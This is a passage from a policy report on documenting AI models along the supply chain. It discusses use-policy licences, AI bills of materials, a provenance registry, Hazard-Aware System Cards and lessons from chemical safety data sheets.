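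Only 106 of the 500 models sampled (21 per cent) had a use policy that the model card or licence mentioned. A policy published separately may have little legal force. Standard open-source licences grant broad rights to use the model for any purpose, which conflicts with a list of banned purposes. American courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that users could reach only by following a link. Developers also have no practical way to see what people do with a model that anyone can download.

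Putting the policy into the licence would solve the first two problems but not the third. The licence's legal force would also be uncertain, because such licences depend mainly on copyright and courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

The proposal may also conflict with the EU's open-source exemption. Under the usual definition, an open-source licence cannot restrict the fields in which people use the work. A developer that adopted the revised licence might therefore lose the exemption and have to supply the documentation that Article 53 requires. That would help downstream firms, but it gives the developer a good reason to stay with the ordinary Apache licence.

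Some licences, including the one for BigCode's models, already have similar terms. Nobody seems to have measured how many people comply with them, but applications rarely kept even the copyright notices that licences required.

### Bills of materials and provenance registries

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, so a company can find which of its products contain a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials extends this to models and datasets. Researchers have tried it on a larger scale than any other format in this section, but most of the lists in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* had no entries for limitations or safety risks.

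Some tools that generate these lists also guard against tampering. AIBoMGen, for instance, creates the list while a developer trains the model and adds a digital signature, which lets a customer check that nobody has altered the list since. The signature would not reveal an error that was already in the list when it was signed.

A bill of materials is most useful when somebody discovers a problem after release. In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) found out how much work it takes to investigate such a problem without one. They started from PLIP, a model that links medical images with text. Its developers had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a dataset that LAION later took offline. Wang and colleagues could not establish whether the 32,000 images included any of child sexual abuse, but PLIP's users would want to know about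 the possibility.

A search of papers and model cards identified at least four other models that relied on PLIP, all in healthcare. Reviewing the information on each downstream model took at least two hours, and the whole investigation took more than 60 hours. At two hours each, one person would need about a year of full-time work to review 1,000 models.

Wang and colleagues propose a public registry that could automatically notify the owners of every affected model when somebody flags a problem. Each model would have a unified model record, a machine-readable file that names the models and datasets behind it. The registry could use these records to trace which models are affected.

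Of these proposals, the registry deals most directly with outdated information, because it would alert firms that have already downloaded a model and have no reason to look at its page again. In 2024 it held just over 50 records, a tiny fraction of the models in use, and the automatic alerts were still only planned.

Its success would depend on developers recording where their models come from, because an alert would stop at the first model whose parent was not recorded. A large hosting platform could reduce this problem by asking for the parent's name at upload. Wang and colleagues hope to work with two such platforms, Hugging Face and Kaggle.

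### The Hazard-Aware System Card

The card that Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose describes a whole product instead of a single model. It lists the components, including the version of each model. Its hazard log records the harms the developer has identified, how likely each one is, and which safeguards are in place. The card also lists the hazards and security flaws the developer has fixed in the current version.

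Every hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, made up of the initials of "AI Safety Hazard", the year of discovery and a running number. Security specialists use similar identifiers, called CVEs, for software flaws. If invented drug doses had a shared number, an application firm could use it to ask its supplier whether the hazard affects the version it rents, instead of describing the problem and hoping the supplier recognises it.

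This works only if everybody uses the same number for the same hazard. No central body assigns the numbers, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues would let each company assign its own. They admit that this could cause confusion and overlapping numbers, but consider it better than having no numbers at all. Two firms that build on the same model could easily give one hazard two numbers, or use one number for two hazards.

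In a hypothetical example of the card in use, users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the hazard a number, strengthens a filter, adds an instruction to the system prompt and publishes a new version of the card. A customer could see what had changed and when. But the card's link to the incident report is internal, so the customer would not learn how often the chatbot had given bad advice.

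To reduce the work of keeping the card current, software would generate much of it whenever the company builds a new version of the product. The same software could block a release if a hazard in the log had no recorded remedy. This should work well for version numbers and filter settings, which the software can read directly, but the software cannot detect a hazard that nobody has tested for.

Red Hat's *Security beyond the model* introduces the company's first system card, for its customer-support chatbot, and calls for a common machine-readable standard. Red Hat has since added cards for other products, covering their purpose, platform and security, and describes them as an "at-a-glance companion" to fuller documents. This shows that one company can produce such cards for its own products, but not yet that customers use them or that a hazard number survives when it passes between companies.

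### What a compulsory format can secure

Most of these measures help to deliver information or keep it current. Few do much to make it right in the first place.

| Measure | Conditions it mainly helps with | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation duty | Passed on, at the first handover | In force, with exemptions |
| California's law | Right at the source, for catastrophic risks | In force |
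| US health-software rule | Passed on, understood | Repeal takes effect from 27 December |
| Safety card with lineage | Passed on, still true | Proposed |
| Licence that includes the card | Passed on | Proposed, though some licences have similar terms |
| AI bill of materials | Passed on | Tried at scale, with hazard fields mostly empty |
| Provenance registry | Up to date | Small prototype in 2024, alerts planned |
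| Hazard-Aware System Card | Passed on, up to date | Red Hat publishes related cards for its own products |

Chemical regulators have gone much further. They require every supplier to provide a data sheet in a fixed format, and they carry out regular inspections. They have been more successful at getting the sheets delivered than at making them accurate. In the REF-11 inspections, suppliers had failed to provide a sheet in about 4 per cent of cases, and inspectors judged content to be incorrect or implausible in 27 per cent of sheets.

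This difference is to be expected, because an inspector can see at once that a sheet is missing but needs time, expertise and a reliable reference to find a wrong exposure limit. Filling in a heading also takes a supplier much less work than investigating a hazard. Both problems would probably be worse for AI models, which have no official list of hazards and can change from one month to the next. A law requiring every fine-tuner to publish a model card with a risk section would very likely produce many more cards, but many of the risk sections might be copied from one another.

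A standard format can still improve accuracy indirectly by making errors easier to find. The BlueGreen Alliance's auditors could check 655 data sheets with software partly because every supplier has to list a product's hazards in Section 2. A comparable rule for AI models could require each safety result to appear with the exact model version, the scoring method and the test questions, unless publishing the questions would help an attacker. A fine-tuner could then repeat the test on its own model, and an inspector could repeat it on the laboratory's model.
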